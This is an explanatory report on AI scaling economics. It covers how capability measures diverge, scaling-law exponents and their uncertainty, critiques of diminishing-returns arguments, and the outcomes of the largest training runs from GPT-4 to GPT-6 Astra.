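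The title of the paper refers to this result: "meek" models, those with small budgets, end up nearly as good as the best. In July 2026, however, the same three researchers and two new co-authors showed that it depends on the choice of loss as the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, replaced loss with a general measure P(C), which has to be smooth in compute and never fall as compute rises. The gap then becomes:

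P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), with b > a > 1

They call a measure *meek* if this gap goes to zero as *t* grows, for every choice of *a*, *b* and C₀, and *mighty* otherwise. They prove two theorems for sorting measures into these classes.

A measure with a ceiling is always meek, meaning that the gap between two developers' scores eventually closes. Both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same maximum. The leader gets close to it sooner but can then barely improve, while the other developer's score is still rising. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a bigger computer adds almost nothing to the win rate against people.

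**A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C,** the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In symbols, the gap closes if and only if

P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The theorem also requires the slope of P against log log C to eventually move in only one direction, which rules out measures that keep speeding up and slowing down.

The boundary lies there because of how the logarithms of the two developers' compute grow. These logarithms, *t* log *a* + log C₀ and *t* log *b* + log C₀, keep moving apart, but their ratio settles at log *b* ÷ log *a*. Taking logarithms again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. A measure that grows exactly like log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap of fixed size. A measure that grows faster leaves a bigger gap, and one that grows more slowly lets the gap close.

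Log log C grows extremely slowly. It rises by the same amount each time compute is squared, for example from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² FLOP. Most measures in use that have no ceiling grow faster.

| How the measure rises with compute | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at a ceiling | Benchmark score, win rate | Closes |
| Like log log C | The boundary case | Stays constant |
| Like log C | Epoch's index | Widens by a fixed amount each year |
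| Like a power of C | Time horizon | Widens exponentially |

Even as the gap widens, the fixed-budget developer gains effective compute every year, so it eventually passes today's frontier on any of these measures. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, it follows its rival's path at about 55% of the speed. Ten years after the two were level, it is where its rival was after five and a half years. The lag is four and a half years whether one measures loss or time horizons. The theorems therefore concern the budget needed to keep up with a competitor, and don't show that any particular capability will always be out of reach for a small developer.

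### What halving the error costs

A measure that makes a gain look small and one that makes it look large can be two ways of writing the same number. Suppose a model answers a question by producing T pieces of text, each of which has to be right. If L is the part of the loss that training can remove, the chance of getting one piece right is about e⁻ᴸ, and the chance of getting them all right is about e⁻ᴸᵀ. The error rate, meaning the chance of getting at least one piece wrong, is roughly L × T when it is small.

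The error L falls in proportion to C⁻ᵅ, where C is compute and α is about 0.154, so halving the error takes 2^(1/α), or roughly 90, times as much compute. Halving it again takes another 90-fold increase. On a benchmark scored out of 100, each 90-fold increase adds half as many points as the one before.

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The number of nines rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Adding one nine takes about three million times as much compute.

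Time horizons are a third way to describe the same improvement. If a long task consists of many independent steps and the model must get every one right, halving its error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. The table starts from a model that fails on one step in ten.

| Effective compute | Success per step | Nines | Steps completed half the time |
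|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90% | 1.0 | 7 |
| 90× | 95% | 1.3 | 14 |
| 8,100× | 97.5% | 1.6 | 27 |
| 730,000× | 98.75% | 1.9 | 55 |

The last 90-fold increase raises the success rate by little more than one percentage point, but it cuts the failure rate by the same factor as the first 90-fold increase did, and it again doubles the length of task the AI can complete.

The factor of 90 is probably far too high for the kind of progress that METR measures. Fogelson and colleagues assume that effective compute at the frontier grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a 90-fold increase would take 22 months, and the time horizon should double in the same period, but METR finds that it doubles every 3.6 months. Either errors on METR's tasks fall much faster with compute than errors in predicting text do, or newer training methods have added more effective compute than the 11-fold figure includes. The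 factor is best treated as the increase in compute needed to halve errors through pretraining alone.

### One model, two engineers

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right more often within each interval. The other wants to give the AI the longest job it can do at an acceptable failure rate.

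The same capability gain can matter much more to one user than to another. In METR's original study, a model's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon, a ratio that determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best 50% horizon rises from 27 hours to 270, about a year of progress at the current rate. For an engineer who checks the code after every hour's worth of human work, the success rate rises from 94.5% to 99.2%, and no budget could have added more than 5.5 percentage points. An engineer who wants long jobs done can hand over tasks ten times as long.

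Even so, those five points may be valuable. The failure rate has dropped from 5.5% to 0.8%, so an engineer who loses an afternoon to every failure would notice a great difference. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only above a 98% success rate. The new model would be the first usable one for those tasks. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. The tenfold gain in task length therefore probably overstates how much the other engineer gains.

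### How far the theorems go

The theorems describe the long run, which can be many years away. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two developers, one with a growing budget and one with a fixed budget, who were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They use METR's older trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. Their formulas imply that the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and is still nearly 3 points ten years after the start, when the growing developer has a time horizon of about 14,000 hours and the fixed-budget developer has one of 67 hours. They present this as a stylised estimate, not a forecast, but it does show that a company can lose a market to a richer rival years before it could catch up on such tasks.

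The framework also assumes that all developers share the same progress in methods, but leading developers keep many of their methods secret. If they kept all of them secret, only cheaper hardware would help the fixed-budget developer, and it would advance at about 13% of its rival's speed instead of 55%. It would still catch up eventually on a measure with a ceiling, since the theorem requires only some shared progress, but catching up would take more than four times as long.

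The gap in compute may not keep growing exponentially, however, because the larger developer has to earn enough to pay for the added compute. Fogelson and colleagues show that if compute instead grows as a power of time, each measure keeps its classification as meek or mighty, although any convergence comes later. Much slower growth could change the result for measures without a ceiling.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their loss argument applies to newer training methods. The argument depends on every model learning to predict the same body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, so a developer with more money could train a model to have skills that barely appear in that text.

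Even when a ceiling on scores keeps gains small, a small gain can still matter if only rank counts. If a government awards a whole contract to the model that performs best, a lead of a tenth of a point wins it. Which measure matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model and can't be proved mathematically. A claim about a "major gain" can be tested only if it specifies the use and the measure.

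### A working definition

For judging claims about budgets, a useful definition of a *major gain* is a tenfold rise in the best available model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The old and new models attempt the same tasks, all with checkable answers. Time horizons have no upper limit, and their growth rate, which matters more here than their exact level, is fairly robust.

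Where nobody has measured time horizons, a benchmark can be used instead. On the success curve used for the two engineers, a tenfold rise in the horizon raises a model's success rate on a given task from about a quarter to about three quarters. A new model that improves by that much on tasks its predecessors usually failed is roughly a major gain in that field.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a major gain takes about a year. The rise in METR's time horizon from GPT-4's four minutes to 27 hours equals about two and a half major gains in under four years, although METR changed its tasks during that period. A developer that says it needs $10 billion for a major gain is therefore claiming that the next year or so of frontier progress will cost that much. Someone who only needs a model to do one-hour tasks reliably may benefit little from such a gain, and might do better to wait for a cheaper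 model.

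## How capability rises with training compute

The argument for large budgets starts from the premise that capability rises predictably with effective compute. Most of the evidence comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs. Developers have relied mostly on two, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022.

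### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They used up to 23 billion *tokens* of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Loss fell along a power law as compute C increased:

loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

Ten times the compute therefore lowered the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude. The network's shape mattered far less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect. This suggested to anyone planning a budget that buying compute was a safer route to a better model than looking for a better design. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, later forecast models costing $10 billion and $100 billion.

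Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that separates the sources of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the *irreducible* loss, the part due to the unpredictability of text, with a fitted value of 1.69.
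- A/Nᵅ is the error due to the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/Dᵝ is the error due to limited training data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The size and data terms together make up the *reducible error*, which is the only part that money can remove.

Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with the earlier paper about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They thought the results differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters,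 on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less training text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### What ten times the compute buys

The law of 2022 has one exponent for size and another for data, but a budget buys compute, which pays for both. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed C has to choose how to divide it. At the best division, moving a little compute from size to data or back no longer lowers the loss, which happens when

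αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

The size and data errors therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. Solving for N and D shows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Put back into the formula, both errors shrink as C⁻ᵏ, where

k = αβ ÷ (α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Increasing training compute tenfold multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, removing about 30% of it. Increasing compute a hundredfold removes about half. The table applies the published constants to a model trained with Chinchilla's compute, split optimally between model size and training data.

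| Training compute | Reducible error | Share removed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.24 | – | 1.93 |
| 10 times as much | 0.17 | 30% | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 0.12 | 51% | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.08 | 65% | 1.77 |

The compute in the last row is slightly above the estimate for Grok 4. The thousandfold increase in compute removes 65% of the reducible error but lowers the total loss by only 8%, because most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text.

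Grok 4's training run cost $1.1 billion. At the same price per FLOP, a run ten times as large would cost $11 billion and remove 30% of the remaining reducible error. A run a hundred times as large would cost $110 billion and remove about half. The first extra $10 billion would remove 30%, and the next $99 billion only another 21 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the developer has enough fresh text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would need about 400 trillion tokens. If the developer ran out of text, a larger model could reduce only the error due to model size, which is about 45% of the reducible error in an optimally trained model. The other 55% would remain however much the developer spent on size alone.

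### How well anyone knows the exponent

The figure of 0.154 is less certain than its three digits suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the charts in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. The refitted formula agrees with the 2022 paper's two other methods, so its advice on dividing a budget still holds.

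Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, list the refitted exponents along with those for three newer families of models. The same derivation turns each pair into a compute exponent:

| Fit | Compute exponent | Removed by 10 times the compute | Removed by 100 times | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 51% | 91 times |
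| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.180 | 34% | 56% | 47 times |
| Lowest of the three newer fits | 0.101 | 21% | 37% | about 960 times |

The fits differ only moderately on the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute, but they differ by a factor of 20 on the cost of halving the error. They therefore give a fairly firm estimate of what $10 billion will buy, but not of how much a given improvement will cost.

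Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 describes how total loss falls with compute, because their law has no term for irreducible loss. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that omit this term find an exponent of about 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that omitting it can easily understate an exponent by a factor of more than two. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, total loss falls at the rate Kaplan and colleagues found when compute is around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about the scale of Kaplan and colleagues' larger runs. The two laws roughly agree there but diverge at larger scales, where irreducible loss makes up a growing share of the total.

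### Predicting loss and predicting tasks

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast GPT-4's loss on a body of its own code before the model was finished. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's final loss fell on that curve. A forecast this accurate is useful to a company about to pay for a large run, although OpenAI fitted the curve for its own methods. The published Chinchilla formula is less dependable for forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute grew. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

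A good forecast of loss is not enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but it left out the 15 hardest and published the result for one of six difficulty groups. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. The score depends on the probabilities the model gives to both the right answer and the few wrong answers on offer. Pretraining loss is an average over all text and contains little information about those wrong answers.

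On tasks with many parts, steady improvement on each part can look like a sudden new ability. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit spoils the answer. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time. A developer that had tracked only whole answers would not have predicted the jump.

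Across many models, however, those trained with more compute tend to have better test scores. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in many subjects. On average, ten times the compute multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2, an increase of 0.79 in log-odds. This would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, 80% to 90%, and 90% to 95%.

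The best statistical evidence that major gains require very large budgets comes from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The top models at the end of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as those at the start. Over the same period, methods that spread through the whole field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But compute explains just 32% of the variation across all 809 models, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. The data also end before most of the progress in reinforcement learning, so the 80% to 90% estimate comes from a period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining.

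### Ord's scaling paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the same laws to argue that scaling works badly. Company charts often show performance rising in a straight line, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by ten, so equal gains in performance require exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take that as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

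Ord cites an exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues, which means compute has to rise by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, to halve the loss. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". In Ord's view, better methods may cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, but the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by as much as before.

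The factor of a million overstates the problem because it applies to the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model at Chinchilla's scale has a loss of about 1.93, of which 1.69 is irreducible. No amount of compute could halve that loss, so failing to halve it is not evidence about the model's ability. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute. Ord also points out that the loss curve in the 2022 paper bends away from a power law, which makes returns look even worse, but an irreducible loss would cause that bend by itself.

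With those corrections, the argument is weaker but still serious. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. By the 2022 law, a 70-fold increase removes 48% of the reducible error if the developer divides the compute well. Training a model with 70 times Grok 4's compute would cost about $77 billion at the same price per FLOP.

Ord accepts that the step might be worth it. Developers had room to raise their spending a thousandfold, and an AI that could do much of the world's work would repay almost any training cost. The value of a model may also rise much faster than its loss falls. In Hao and Merrill's simple version of this idea, each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. The revenue from a small gain in quality then depends on how many customers' minimums it passes. If many lie just above the present level,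 a 1% fall in loss could open a large market. This answers the complaint about returns, but it relies on a guess about demand that cannot be tested with any scaling law.

### The curve that flattens at 95%

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, makes a similar case by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy on the MMLU-Pro test as training compute grows. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Far along the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. Shukla treats 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence and concludes that scale alone will not produce it.

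The fit is weak evidence for a wall. Shukla calibrated the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The paper also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but that is Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is 0.154. With 0.34, ten times the compute would remove 54% of the error instead of 30%, so the curve flattens too early. An S-shaped curve also has a ceiling by construction, as does any test scored out of 100. Mertens and colleagues' steady gain of 0.79 in log-odds produces the same flattening. Starting from 95%, ten times the compute adds less than 3 points, though it more than halves the number of wrong answers.

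The scores of later models do not show that they have beaten Shukla's curve. In mid-2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, an independent ranking, was 89.8%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That is just below the level the curve reaches at 10²⁵ FLOP, so if Google used more compute than that, the model lies below the curve.

Newer models may never get a comparable score, because testers have switched to other benchmarks. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations. That month, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that top scores were above 90% on 105 of the 295 percentage-scored benchmarks tracked by the site BenchLM.

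Scores kept rising on measures without a ceiling. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's score rose from 150 with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 161 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. So progress continued after MMLU-Pro had stopped registering it. The index doesn't measure how much of that progress came from more training compute, which is what Shukla's claim is about.

### CSET's trillion-dollar projection

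In a CSET brief, Lohn estimated diminishing returns in dollars. He took the *GPT-4 Technical Report*'s curve for 23 fairly easy HumanEval problems, assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and extended the curve. By this estimate, a $10 million model would write a working program about 65% of the time, a $100 million model about 75%, a $1 billion model about 80%, and a $1 trillion model about 90%.

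The record on HumanEval was already 94.4% when Lohn published the projection in December 2023. A team had reached it by adapting GPT-4, which on its own scored 67% on the full test. According to the curve, reaching 94.4% by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Lohn reported this in the brief and took it as evidence that inventive use of existing models can beat large investment.

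Other developers soon caught up on the test as well. R&D World, quoting Stanford's AI Index, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on HumanEval shrank from 31.6 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 3.7 a year later. Gaps tend to close on tests with a maximum score, so this is weaker evidence about the two countries' general abilities than it seems.

Nobody has refuted the projection, because it applied only to a larger GPT-4 built in the same way, and no developer has published such a model's results on those 23 problems. But it failed as a guide to how much money a good programming model would need. Lohn also expected diminishing returns to slow the growth of the largest runs. Yet Grok 4 came 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 25 times as much compute, which is growth of about fourfold a year. Developers evidently thought the smaller gains were still worth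 the money.

### What the laws imply for a budget

Scaling laws let a developer forecast fairly well how far additional compute will reduce a model's loss, or prediction error, given a fixed method and enough fresh text. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that more compute in initial training still improves models, while a growing share of the gains comes from techniques applied afterwards. Scaling laws alone cannot show whether a major gain requires a large budget.

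Taken literally, the loss laws imply that if a task is a series of independent steps, a tenfold longer time horizon takes about three million times the compute. That would cost more than $3 quadrillion at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Developers have been making about one such gain a year while spending tens of billions of dollars, so most of the progress must have come from something the loss laws leave out, such as better methods.

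The work on Chinchilla shows that a change of method can save a large amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with less than a quarter of the compute by dividing it well between model size and training text. The 2020 law, which was fitted to models trained with the earlier method, did not predict this saving.

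## What the largest training runs delivered

If major gains in capability require very large training runs, the models trained with the most compute should also be the most capable. GPT-4 fit this pattern, but most of the very large runs of 2025 produced no clear leader. The best models of 2026 are close in capability, even though their training compute may differ by a factor of three or more.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has replaced Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that it has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly twice Grok 4's figure and would cost about $2 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP. The table compares the best-known large runs with GPT-4. The figures for Behemoth and GPT-5 follow Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025),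 and the multiple for GPT-4.5 comes from the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | over 10²⁶ | over 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | about 10 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta, unreleased | over 6 × 10²⁵ | over 3 |
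| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 25 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | under 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | undisclosed | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ | about 47 |
| Gemini 4 | Google, autumn 2026 | undisclosed | – |

### GPT-4, the best case for scale

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 70 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, the training run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. METR puts GPT-3's 50% time horizon at around ten seconds and GPT-4's at about four minutes. That is roughly a 25-fold rise, and a tenfold rise counts as a major gain.

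Methods also changed in the nearly three years between the two models. If they improved threefold a year, they multiplied effective compute by about 20, on top of the 70- to 100-fold increase in physical compute. Physical compute would then account for about 60% of the total increase in effective compute, counted in factors of ten.

OpenAI also used human ratings to teach GPT-4 to follow instructions, but this probably explains little of its success on exams. In its technical report, the company found that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size, data or training method in the report, so outsiders can't separate the effects any further.

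### GPT-4.5 and the "wall"

In autumn 2024, news outlets declared scaling dead. Companies were reportedly no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs, and people began to speak of a "wall". GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the slowdown a few months later.

OpenAI aimed for another tenfold increase in compute with GPT-4.5. No single cluster was big enough, so the company had to spread the training over several, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who is quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of its smaller GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

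Yet GPT-4.5 was about as good as its compute implied. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* treats Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, so its methods had little time to improve from one to the next. Their benchmark scores therefore show fairly well how much extra pretraining compute improves a model by itself. GPT-4.5's improvement on GPT-4 matched that trend or was slightly better.

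The loss figures also show no sign that larger training runs have stopped helping. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4.5 scored 0.876, nearly 4% lower than GPT-4. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a fall of about 2.3% for a tenfold increase in compute at GPT-4's scale. The comparison is loose because the formula describes ordinary text rather than OpenAI's code.

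GPT-4.5 looked bad mainly because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve a model. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for OpenAI's models on its own internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table combines those scores with the loss figures, both as reported by the Chinese trade publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
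|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. The two models have the same pretraining loss, so better pretraining can hardly explain the difference. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, mostly through reinforcement learning.

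Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the training that follows. With the new reasoning techniques, the developer would get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

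So GPT-4.5 is poor evidence that scale had stopped working. It's much better evidence that scale had become the expensive option.

### Large runs without a lasting lead

By then, the models trained with the most compute were already no longer always the best performers. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. One of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, which was 15 times GPT-4's and more than a major gain. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, its training run would have cost less than about $130 million.

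Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of these models but did not clearly beat the best of them on benchmarks. Meta never released it, so outsiders can't check whether the problem was the scale, the data or some other part of the training. Its results show that a large budget doesn't guarantee a major gain in capability, though such a gain may still require one.

xAI had more success. Five months after Grok 3, it used up to five times as much compute on Grok 4. Both models put xAI among the leading developers. But Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By September 2026 the three models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

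Andrew Lohn of CSET thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result because algorithms are harder to come by than money. If that is right, Grok 4 suggests that a large budget can quickly bring a newcomer to the frontier, even with less experience than its rivals. Spending more didn't put xAI further ahead, as one would expect if its rivals' methods were worth several times its extra compute.

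### GPT-5 as a smaller run

GPT-5 was the first numbered GPT model without a large increase in training compute, and it probably used less than GPT-4.5. The review *GPT-5* collected verdicts from people with good records of judging models in their own fields, and their consensus was that the improvement was incremental. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, noticed no clear progress in mathematics.

OpenAI hadn't scaled up GPT-5, so it is odd that some people took it as further proof that scaling had reached its limit. If GPT-5 disappointed, the reason may be that the run was too small. It still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, so that gain clearly didn't require a larger run.

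Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI wanted to apply the new reasoning techniques to the largest model it could but ran out of time. Experiments on larger models take longer and use more compute, and good training tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers would not wait for OpenAI to catch up.

GPT-5 needed a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI developed it with a larger research budget. The company's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI calls quite uncertain.

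### Why the runs stopped growing for a while

People who rejected the idea of a wall gave two explanations for the pause in size. The first was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Using a hundred times GPT-4's compute in a run of about three months would take some 800,000 H100s. OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Transformer quoted one estimate that serving customers took up 44% of them. Josh You said it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up half the company's GPUs for three months.

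He also pointed out that making models a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. Doing it every three years requires almost fivefold growth each year, which is ambitious but perhaps possible.

xAI's Memphis site was thought to be the only one large enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but even xAI probably used far less compute than that. Other companies would have had to link several data centres for a run that size, which is less efficient.

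The other explanation was that developers had better uses for their chips. Reinforcement learning had received so little compute before 2024 that a developer could multiply it many times at little added cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that further scaling of pretraining was on hold until reasoning caught up, and that once the easy gains ran out, both would again need exponentially more compute for each further step.

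Under both explanations, larger runs would return, whereas under a true wall they would not, or would disappoint if they did. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 each month. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken about two and a half months. Epoch AI had predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits both forecasts.

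### OpenAI's return to larger pretraining

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's largest training project so far. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at the company, said OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, Astra used nearly five times as much as GPT-4.5.

Astra was a clear advance over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% against Sol's 65.7% and took about half as long per task. It scored four points higher than Sol on Epoch AI's index.

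OpenAI attributes the gain to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say how much each contributed. The model's design also changed. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning it passes data through some of the same layers more than once. A looped model does more calculation per parameter, so even comparing model sizes would not be straightforward.

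Pretraining improved in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss differed little among the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of nearly three years, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The faster decline begins with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

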